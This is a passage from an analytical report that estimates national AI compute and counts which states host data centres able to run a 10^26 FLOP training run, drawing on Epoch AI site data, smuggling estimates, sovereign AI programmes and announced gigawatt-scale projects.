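The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as its ordinary processors and memory, and the IT overhead is the 14% allowance for networking and storage.

The researchers usually have to infer the type of chip from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened, and a wrong guess can change the estimate more than an error in the cooling model. A building with 190 megawatts of IT power could hold about 131,000 H100s. It could hold only 91,000 B200s in Nvidia's GB200 servers, because each B200 is rated at 1.2 kilowatts, but each runs about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the total would be about 227,000 H100e.

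Based on the product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction. In practice the model has been more accurate. Where Epoch AI had another value to compare with, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. This range makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

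Comparing several independent sources can narrow the range of estimates. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Few sites outside the United States have this much evidence. Rules on publishing permits vary around the world, and China often encloses its substations in ordinary-looking buildings. Some designs are hard to assess in any country, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

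On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of sites covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is uncertain. Coverage would be about 31% if the true total were 1.5 times the estimate, and 69% if it were two-thirds of the estimate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts coverage in July at about 27% and the capacity of the sites at 12 million H100e. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a world total of 44 million H100e for July, which is too high because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

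The missing half is probably spread across countries differently from the half in the database. Most of the recorded sites are in the United States, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make coverage more balanced. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing and that together they could hold a lot of compute. These sites matter for a count of states because 16,000 H100s need only about 23 megawatts. The total for a state's recorded sites is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all its compute.

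### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of AI compute range from about 5% to 18%, and much of the difference comes from what they measure. The clearest example is Epoch AI's ownership data, where China's share is around 5% in H100 equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI.

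Both can be true because Chinese hardware does less computing per watt. China's 5% of the world's compute uses 11.5% of the power, a ratio of 2.3. The other 95% of compute uses 88.5% of the power, a ratio of about 0.93. An H100e in China therefore uses about two and a half times as much electricity as one elsewhere.

The H20 shows how this happens. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Each has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so together they equal about 224,000 H100e. But an H20 is rated at 400 watts and an H100 at 700, so H20s have almost four times as much rated power per H100e. Counting chips also overstates China's compute. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing performance, so the average chip in China is about half as fast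 as the average chip elsewhere.

The share in H100e is the right one for training, but it undervalues the H20 for inference. The H20 has high memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory), and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Europe 2031 uses gigawatts because it mainly compares Europe with the United States. Both use the same hardware, so the choice of unit makes little difference to that comparison.

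The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It used two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e in total, and adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undiscovered cases. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the amount each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

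The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of the trade has been detected. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e, which is well inside the range. This gives the range less support than an independent estimate would, because both estimates draw on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

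Counting smuggled chips raises China's share considerably. Its legal imports and domestic production came to about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. The median estimate of smuggling brings that to almost 1.9 million, or roughly 9% of a world stock of about 21 million. The low estimate gives a share of about 7%, and the high one about 13%. The world total stays the same because sales figures already include the smuggled chips under other owners.

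| Estimate of China's share | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, early 2025 | 15% | Performance of known clusters in China |
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | H100e that Chinese companies bought legally |
| Europe 2031, from the same ownership data | 11.5% | Power of the chips, in gigawatts |
| Ownership estimate plus smuggled chips, end of 2025 | About 9% (7–13%) | H100e, with the range from the smuggling estimate |
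| Epoch AI, by customs records and production, since 2022 | About 10% | Computing performance that ended up in China |
| 何, reporting the same research | About 18% | Number of chips, whatever their speed |

The ownership estimate that includes smuggled chips is close to the customs estimate. Part of the agreement may be luck because they cover slightly different periods, but about 10% is a reasonable working figure for China's share of compute measured in H100e. That would be about 4 million H100e out of a stock of 40 million. The estimates for the United States vary less relative to their size, at 75% of known clusters in early 2025 and 72% of the compute traced through customs records. A 72% share would be about 29 million H100e.

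### The share left for other states

Those two shares leave about 18% for all other states combined, or roughly 7 million H100e, about 450 times the threshold of 16,000. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at about 5%, mostly in the Nordic countries, down from 6–7% in early 2025. That would leave perhaps 13% for the Gulf states, Canada, Latin America, and Asia outside China.

These shares can fall while the amounts of compute behind them keep rising. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, more than its share of the existing stock. If the world added about 12 million H100e in those six months, the 22% that went elsewhere, including to China, was still over 2.5 million.

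The smuggling estimate also affects these states. An analyst who adds 660,000 smuggled H100e to China's total must subtract them from other states' totals. That is about a sixth of the roughly 4 million H100e that the rest of the world would have had at the end of 2025 before this subtraction. A state that imported 50,000 H100e and passed most of them on could appear well above a threshold of 16,000 when it is actually below it.

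National shares are too coarse for counting states. If the world stock is 40 million H100e, a state needs only 0.04% of it to reach 16,000. A state could have almost 200,000, which is more than 10% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and still appear as 0% in a table that rounds to whole percentages. A forecaster has to find the individual sites to decide whether such a state counts.

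## Finding which states have frontier-scale sites today

At least eight states appear to have an operating site that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. Only two of them, the United States and Malaysia, have a confirmed site with more than 10% of the capacity of the world's largest. Both counts come mostly from Epoch AI's site database, which now covers 99 sites. Some of its "current" figures are forecasts, so a forecaster has to check the evidence for each one.

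### Operating or only expected to operate

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the current capacity of this site in Johor, Malaysia, at 473 megawatts and 584,000 H100e. About half of this is well supported. In January 2026, six of the ten buildings looked complete or were already running, and the site's operator, DayOne, reported 390 megawatts in service across Johor, mostly at Nusajaya. From this, Epoch AI estimated that 240 megawatts and 282,000 H100e were operating at the site. The other four buildings still had construction work around them in April. Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity, and has counted them as operating since 2 October without an image newer than April's.

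Forecasts like this can be months off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of total power in February 2026. In April the site had about 560,000 H100e, which implies only about 600 megawatts.

The same problem affects the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100e at the Abu Dhabi site from 1 December 2026, but relies on an image from November 2025. On 23 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no computing capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings are finished and that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before normal use. If fitting out the buildings takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes for a similar stage at a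 Chinese site, they will open in early 2027. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the developer has not yet delivered its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi site, also has capacity abroad. Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch AI's database as of 4 September, lists a site in New York State with about 72,000 H100e that a G42 subsidiary leases. Those chips count towards the United States because it hosts the site.

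The summary text that accompanies the database can also be out of date or incomplete. An older version, covering 96 sites, still gave the August estimate of 1.112 million H100e for Colossus 2, while the version covering 99 sites gives 1.475 million. Both versions list only two sites outside the United States, both in Malaysia, so a forecaster who relied on the summary would miss the sites in Britain, China, Norway and several other states.

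### The largest known site in each state

The table lists the largest known operating site in eight states, plus the Emirates. The British, Indonesian and Australian figures come from Globaia's copy of the database, the Norwegian figure from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*, and the Portuguese figure from data that Epoch AI published in June. Shares are relative to Colossus 2, which has 1.475 million H100e.

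| State | Site | Operator or chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 | Date of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 100% | November 2026 |
| Malaysia | Nusajaya | DayOne; chip owner unknown | 240 (473 forecast) | 282,000 (584,000 forecast) | 19% (40%) | January 2026 (October) |
| United Kingdom | Waltham Cross | Google | 88 | 124,000 | 8.4% | September 2025 |
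| Indonesia | Batam | Oracle (likely) | 72 | 84,000 | 5.7% | April 2026 |
| China | Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 5.5% | August 2026 |
| Norway | Øvrebø | CoreWeave | 42 | 51,000 | 3.5% | July 2025 |
| Australia | Southgate Melbourne | Firmus | 41 | 46,500 | 3.2% | August 2026 (forecast) |
| Portugal | Sines | Nscale | Not stated | 32,000 | 2.2% | April 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | None yet; Abu Dhabi in commissioning | G42 (likely) | 0 | 0 | 0% | December 2026 |

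France, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan and South Korea are missing from the table, but they are best treated as unclassified rather than as states without such sites. Judging by the Melbourne site, which has 18,400 recent Nvidia chips, 14 megawatts of similar hardware is enough to reach 16,000 H100e. Most of these five states probably have a site of that size.

Epoch AI's power figures cover only the part of each site that serves AI chips. At Nusajaya, for example, Epoch AI leaves out three older buildings because the site's second phase was reportedly the first in the region to support large-scale AI computing. A company's figure for a whole campus may include ordinary servers as well as cooling.

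The Melbourne site, by contrast, has more cooling than its announced chips need. Epoch AI counts only those chips, so its estimate could be too low. The estimate is also partly a forecast, because construction did not look quite finished in May and Epoch AI assumed the site would open three months later.

Norway could soon move up the table. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100e for a second Norwegian site in the last quarter of 2026, although the site was still under construction in August. The projection assumes only 92 megawatts of IT power, so each megawatt would provide about 2.4 times as much computing as at Colossus 2, which would require much newer chips. With the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, the site would have about 109,000 H100e, or 7% of the leader's capacity instead of 18%.

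### How Epoch AI measured Huawei's Horinger site

The estimate that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity comes from an Epoch AI report published on 6 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated the same day, gives the evidence for each building.

Workers began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Two later received enough cooling for AI chips, but the northern one did not, so the estimate leaves it out. For the other two, the researchers used satellite images to judge when each building started operating. One sign was coloured streaks on the cooling fans, which appear when the fans are spinning because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment.

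Building 1 had these streaks in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapour above some of its cooling towers suggested that it was still running. Building 4 also had cooling towers by then, but they had no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI did not count it as operating until May, when the image showed coloured streaks and cars parked in front. Building 5 followed in August. Together the three buildings have an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e.

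The images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei uses its own Ascend 910B and 910C AI chips. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported share for the wider Horinger development area. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e, still less than the 147,500 needed to reach 10% of Colossus 2.

The 7% fits an earlier estimate for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave it 946 megawatts and 1.112 million H100e on 12 August. Horinger has 18% as much power, and each of its megawatts provides about 40% as much computing:

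0.18 × 0.40 ≈ 0.07

Power accounts for more of the gap than chip efficiency, but efficiency also matters a good deal. In Globaia's copy of the September data, each Ascend 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100 and uses about 1.6 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the power for other equipment. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300. A B200 uses about 2.1 kilowatts but is two and a half times as fast as an H100. If Horinger had the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100e, well above the 10% threshold.

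Colossus 2 now has 1.475 million H100e, and Horinger has 5.5% of that. Horinger's share may be back at 7% by the end of the year. A local government notice indicates that Huawei had completed Building 2 by about 23 September, and Epoch AI adds three months for installing servers, which gives an estimated opening date of 22 December. If Building 2 opens then, the site will have 104,000 H100e.

### Whether China has larger sites

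Estimates for individual Chinese sites have changed a lot within months. In September, Epoch AI put Horinger at 117,000 H100e because it assumed that Building 2 had been operating since February. That was 10.5% of the August estimate of Colossus 2's capacity, so China would have passed a 10% test. Epoch AI has since moved the start of Building 2 to December, which puts China back below the threshold.

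Epoch AI made an even larger revision to its estimate for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, near Beijing, cutting it from 130,000 H100e in June to 32,000 by September. For the later estimate, it assumes that six buildings with 169 megawatts of IT power hold about 213,000 of Nvidia's slower H20s. Zhangbei therefore has almost exactly as much IT power as Horinger but less than half the computing capacity.

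China may have larger sites than Horinger and Zhangbei. If it has about 4 million H100e, as the customs and ownership estimates suggest, these two sites together hold less than 3% of that compute. The rest could be spread across almost fifty more sites the size of Horinger, concentrated in a few much larger ones, or split between the two. Huawei, for instance, has another AI campus at Wuhu. The five largest sites in the database by IT power are all American, and the fifth has 636 megawatts, so a Chinese site could be more than three times as large as Horinger and still rank below them.

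### How many states pass each threshold

These counts use each state's largest known site. They include capacity that was probably operating by early December 2026 and leave out the sites in Abu Dhabi and Narvik.

| Threshold for the largest site | H100e needed | States known to pass | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of Colossus 2 | 147,500 | United States, Malaysia | 2 |
| 1% of Colossus 2 | 14,750 | United States, Malaysia, United Kingdom, Indonesia, China, Norway, Australia, Portugal | 8 |
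| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 16,000 | The same eight | 8 |

Malaysia would be in the first row even without the capacity forecast for its newest buildings, because the 282,000 H100e already operating in January are almost twice the requirement. Britain's result is more sensitive to the threshold. Waltham Cross would pass if Colossus 2 still had its August capacity, because the threshold would then be lower, at about 111,000 H100e. If Abu Dhabi and Narvik both open by the end of December with their projected capacity, the 10% count will rise to four.

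The count of eight is probably too low, since the database misses many smaller sites and five large economies remain unclassified. The Emirates would be the ninth state if its Abu Dhabi site opened. The count is less likely to be too high, although Australia's site might have opened late and Portugal's would be borderline if the developer trained in a 16-bit format. The other six states would still qualify.

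A 10% rule for single sites includes Malaysia but excludes China, even though China's estimated national stock is more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. The rule tests for a large number of efficient chips in one place. A state whose chips are less efficient or spread over many sites can fail it despite having far more total computing power than a state that passes. A forecaster who used the rule to assess a US-China agreement would therefore leave out China.

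Missing data makes this worse. Most of China's chips are at sites other than Horinger and Zhangbei, so its result at 10% is better recorded as "unknown" than as "no". The national stock is a safer measure for China until researchers locate more of its chips.

### Hosting a site and training a model there

A state can pass any of these thresholds even if no one has trained a leading model there. Fans and cooling towers look the same whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data centre covers both uses. It also does not require the buildings at a site to be networked together, so a site's total can include chips that could not easily work on the same training run.

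Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya and doesn't name a user, so the ten buildings might serve one developer or several unrelated customers. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a possible user of Waltham Cross and OpenAI as a possible user of the operating Norwegian site, but marks both as speculative. Even at Colossus 2, three companies share the chips: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

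Conversely, a developer can train an important model without a site near the top of the table. Under the assumptions behind the thresholds, a 90-day run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would need only about 640 H100e, less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. A site that small would need about one megawatt of IT power.

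## Judging national programmes and announced sites

A 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days requires 16,000 H100e, and eight states are known to have a site with that capacity. Companies and governments have announced gigawatt-scale sites in at least seven other states. With the mix of chips in Colossus 2, a gigawatt of IT power would provide about 1.2 million H100e, so each of the seven would pass the threshold after building less than 2% of one such site. Reaching 10% of the capacity of the world's largest site is much harder, and which states manage it depends on which projects get finished and when.

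### What governments are paying for

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) updated in August 2026, lists 185 sovereign AI projects. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers makes up 59% of the projects, AI models 32% and data sets 9%. Infrastructure is growing fastest, with more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

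Ten states account for about 90% of the disclosed spending, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. In other states, the disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. At that price, and with Colossus 2's mix of chips, 16,000 H100e cost roughly $500 million. Most governments outside the top ten have not disclosed enough spending to pass the 10^26 threshold with public money, so their spending probably won't affect the count. Their states may still pass the threshold, since companies operate the largest known sites in all eight states that pass it now.

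CNAS's spending totals combine figures from roadmaps, statements of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and past spending, because the documents it relies on don't consistently distinguish between them. A government that has published a $10 billion roadmap but spent only $200 million could therefore have the same total in the index as one that has spent the full $10 billion. At Epoch AI's price, the first would have about 6,000 H100e and the second about 310,000.

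A project's budget can be a poor guide to its computing power, even when the project is already running. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud as operational, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. If the project had 4,000 B200s, they would provide about 10,000 H100e and cost roughly $320 million, including the building. The budget must therefore cover a lot besides those chips, or the project must have many more than 4,000. The index also includes much smaller projects, such as a French supercomputer extension with 112 AI chips and a $4.2 million project at the University of Cape Town. Because projects vary so much in size, a forecaster should look up the number of chips in each one and ignore the number of projects.

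### The EU's gigafactories

The EU wants to support up to seven "AI gigafactories", each of which could be far smaller than a gigawatt. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives a minimum of 75,000 advanced AI chips for four of them and 100,000 for the other three. With B200s, sites of these minimum sizes would have about 190,000 and 250,000 H100e and need about 160 and 210 megawatts of IT power. Both would have more than 10% of Colossus 2's present capacity. But the 10% threshold is likely to reach at least 510,000 H100e by late 2028, and a site with 100,000 chips would then pass only if each chip were about five times as fast as an H100.

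Seven gigafactories also won't necessarily be seven large sites. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the tender, allows a consortium to spread one gigafactory over several locations or even several member states (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

The financing is mostly uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion plan in which the EU and its member states would contribute about €10 billion and private investors the rest. According to Open Future, the only firm EU commitment is around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Most of the public money would come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and would buy computing time, so the consortia would have to raise most of the construction costs themselves. The seven sites would need at least 600,000 B200s in total,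 which would cost about $48 billion at Epoch AI's price, well above €30 billion at recent exchange rates.

EuroHPC JU opened the tender on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders on large public contracts often wait until the last days.

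The later extensions are more informative. The tender has two parts. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the first part to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit funds. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported another extension, to 30 December, presumably for the second part, since the first already had a later deadline. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

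Counting proposals would have greatly overstated what the EU's AI gigafactory programme can deliver. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* records 76 expressions of interest in 2025, for 60 sites in 16 member states, but at most seven projects can win. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the Stargate site in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, the month the EU collected those proposals. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 chips, the minimum for the larger type of gigafactory.

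### Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan and India

Saudi Arabia's main programme is Humain, a company backed by the country's sovereign wealth fund. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper report *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026) said that Humain planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Building 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, so the first round would cover just over 1%. But $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts, or 78,000 H100e. If Humain raised that sum and spent it all on one data centre, Saudi Arabia would easily pass the 10^26 threshold but remain far below 10% of Colossus 2.

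South Korea has shown that it can train a fairly large model, though not that it has a frontier-scale site. According to CNAS, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. The model uses 33 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), and its training data contains about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so one pass through the data would require about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twice the cap that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose.

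The same figures suggest that the consortium achieved only 10–15% of the chips' peak speed, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. At that rate, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly 40,000 to 60,000 H100e, rather than the 16,000 needed at 40% of peak. This estimate is rough and comes from one model, but it is a reason not to assume that every national programme will reach 40%.

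Japan is one of the two largest spenders in the CNAS index, but Europe 2031 lists no gigawatt-scale site there. It does note plans for Japanese data centres of several hundred megawatts. One of these would be enough for the 10^26 threshold, and one of about 430 megawatts could reach 10% of the largest site projected for late 2028, even with today's chips.

India relies partly on tax policy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data centre operators that serve customers worldwide. They expect this to help less than faster approvals would. The American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to start operating a 100-megawatt data centre there.

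### Announced gigawatt-scale sites

The table starts from Europe 2031's list of announcements and adds Australia from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. "Unconfirmed" means a project has been announced but there is no firm evidence of construction. Some of these projects may have started.

| State | Announced capacity (GW) | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | First 0.2 GW in commissioning; later phases under revision |
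| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 | Unconfirmed; Humain says its wider plans are on schedule |
| India | 3, 1 and 1 | Unconfirmed |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 | Unconfirmed |
| Canada | 2.4 and 1.2 | Unconfirmed |
| Brazil | 1.5 and 1 | Unconfirmed |
| France | Gigawatt-scale, size not stated | Unconfirmed |
| Portugal | Gigawatt-scale, size not stated | Unconfirmed |
| Australia | Gigawatt-scale, size not stated | Unconfirmed |

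The announcements with a stated size add up to 23.6 gigawatts. Finished buildings account for 0.2 gigawatts of that, or less than 1%, all of it in Abu Dhabi. Europe 2031 cautions that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may be less likely to go ahead than those in the United States or Europe.

Some of these figures may also include cooling. Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, was announced at 1 gigawatt and $30 billion. That price matches Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling, while a gigawatt of IT power would cost $38 billion. If the announced gigawatt includes cooling, the site will be able to power about a fifth fewer chips than it could with a full gigawatt of IT power.

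### How planned capacity can mislead

Lists of planned clusters make computing power look much more evenly spread than it is. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's cluster data to chart existing capacity up to July 2025 and planned capacity up to 2030. The Federal Reserve published the figures behind the charts in 16-bit operations per second, and the table converts them to H100e.

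| Capacity in the data, without China | United States | EU | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating in July 2025 | 1.4 million (83%) | 0.09 million (5%) | 0.2 million (12%) |
| Existing and planned, by end of 2027 | 15.8 million (85%) | 0.3 million (2%) | 2.5 million (13%) |
| Existing and planned, by end of 2030 | 41.3 million (54%) | 2.6 million (3%) | 32.6 million (43%) |

Plans up to the end of 2027 leave the shares almost unchanged. Taken at face value, the last row implies that the rest of the world's share will rise from 12% to 43%, but nearly all of that shift comes from projects dated after 2027. Two-thirds of the rest of the world's planned total appears only in the December 2030 figure, which also includes some smaller clusters with no stated year.

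A few very large announcements can greatly affect such a total. With Colossus 2's mix of chips, 5 gigawatts of IT power in the Emirates would provide 5.9 million H100e, or 18% of everything planned in the rest of the world. Removing that campus would lower the rest of the world's share from 43% to about 38%.

The data also leaves out a lot of near-term American capacity, because many clusters are missing from the data set and companies don't announce everything they build. It shows about 10 million H100e in the United States by the end of 2026, but the estimate from customs records already implies about 29 million. The American total also stays flat from the end of 2027 until 2030. A likely reason is that companies can build a site in the United States in about two years, so they don't need to announce one for 2029 yet. The pipeline therefore probably overstates the rest of the world's future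 share, because it includes distant projects that may never happen and omits American projects that nobody has announced.

De Soyres and colleagues say that the planned capacity is not a forecast. It is more useful as a list of projects to investigate one by one.

### Money and electricity

Building all 23.6 gigawatts would cost about $900 billion if the announcements refer to IT power, or about $700 billion if they include cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026 alone, so the industry as a whole could afford this over several years. But these projects have to compete for the money with sites in the United States, where most of it goes now.

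Electricity limits how much compute a state can host more than whether it can host a frontier-scale site. According to Epoch AI (2025), 30 gigawatts of data centres would equal about 5% of the average load on the American grid and 2.5% on the Chinese grid, but 90% on the British grid. One gigawatt is therefore about 3% of the British load. Britain could probably power one or two sites of that size, but it could not add thirty without almost doubling its electricity supply.

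The Emirates face a similar problem with a single project. At full capacity, the 5-gigawatt campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current power demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country would have to build many new power stations or divert power from homes and factories.

Smaller sites need so little power that the national grid is rarely the obstacle. Including cooling, 16,000 H100e of recent chips need less than 0.1% of the British load. A site with 10% of the largest site's compute in late 2028 would likely need 510,000 H100e, which would take about 600 megawatts in total, or 1.8% of the British load. A local grid may still lack a spare connection of that size. Some operators avoid waiting for a connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, and operators expect to generate power on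 site at about 30% of planned American data centres.

### Time to power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that how quickly a data centre gets power and starts running matters more than any other local factor they tested. They modelled the costs and revenue of a 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries. A typical American data centre would be worth about $10 billion to its owner. A one-year delay would reduce that by $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled, $338 million if the data centre lost state tax incentives and $172 million if servers faced a moderate tariff.

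Delay is expensive because the chips could be earning nearly $200 million a month. Most of that revenue still arrives later, but it is worth less then, and some of the capital sits idle. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model, so it matters less than many people assume. Most of the capital pays for chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere.

The study also estimates how long a project takes from approval to first operation. It counts a project as approved once the developer has all major permits and a confirmed source of power, so the estimate excludes planning. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. Subtracting these times from the end of 2030 gives the latest date by which a typical project needs approval.

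| State | Months from approval to first operation | Latest approval to start by end of 2030 | Latest approval for full capacity by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 (before any war delay) | February 2029 | February 2028 |
| United States | 24 | December 2028 | December 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | February 2028 | February 2027 |
| South Korea | 40 | August 2027 | August 2026 |
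| Germany | 42 | June 2027 | June 2026 |

A typical South Korean or German project that lacks approval today would not reach full capacity by the end of 2030. It could still have enough chips running by then for a 10^26 FLOP training run, because the first building alone would probably hold enough of them.

Individual projects can be much faster or slower than these averages. The first phase at Abilene opened about sixteen months after construction began, and Epoch AI found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. The averages rest partly on announced timelines, which tend to be optimistic. The model relies mostly on public data because companies keep much of the relevant information secret. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the exact number of months.

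The ranking could change by 2030 if governments speed up approvals. The United States comes second in the model, behind the Emirates, but would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer. India would rise from fifth to second if its projects were a year faster.

The model is better at predicting where companies will build than what governments will do. A government that wants computing power for its armed forces or its own language may accept a delay that would make a company go elsewhere. But most sovereign programmes, like the EU's gigafactories, get much of their money from private partners, who can choose a faster country.

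### War risk in the Gulf

The Emirates lead that ranking only if the Iran war is ignored. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked.

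Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two scenarios for the war. In the milder one, projects take six months longer, construction costs other than computer equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital each year. A data centre in the Emirates would then be worth 1.7% less than one in the United States. In the prolonged scenario, the delay is a year, those construction costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1% a year. The Emirates would then fall to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

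Even the second version may underestimate insurance costs. The study cites an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. If full cover for a $30 billion site cost 5% a year, the annual bill would be $1.5 billion instead of the $300 million that the prolonged version assumes. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner might insure only part of the site or rely on a government guarantee.

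So far, the war seems to have changed the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus more than the first. Reuters spoke to six people familiar with the project, and four said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering air defences and underground buildings, and may put facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision, or how much the changes would add to the cost.

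Splitting the campus would affect counts based on site size more than counts based on national stock. If the remaining 4 gigawatts became eight sites of 500 megawatts, each would have about 590,000 H100e with today's chips, enough to meet a threshold of 10% of the largest site projected for late 2028. If it became forty sites of 100 megawatts, none would meet the threshold, although the national stock would be the same. Underground sites would be harder to measure from satellite images, though they would still need to release their heat outside.

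### Discounting an announcement

A forecaster can turn an announcement into an estimate by checking how far the project has got. Most projects have to secure land, permits, a grid connection, finance and chips, finish construction, and start operating, though not always in that order. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, and some developers start building before they have all their finance.

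The forecaster first divides the project into phases, since a company may have finished one building and not yet bought land for the next. The forecaster then finds the last stage that each phase has reached without skipping an earlier one. A finished building with no source of power should count only as having a permit. Multiplying each phase's capacity by a weight for its stage gives an estimate of how much will be running by 2030.

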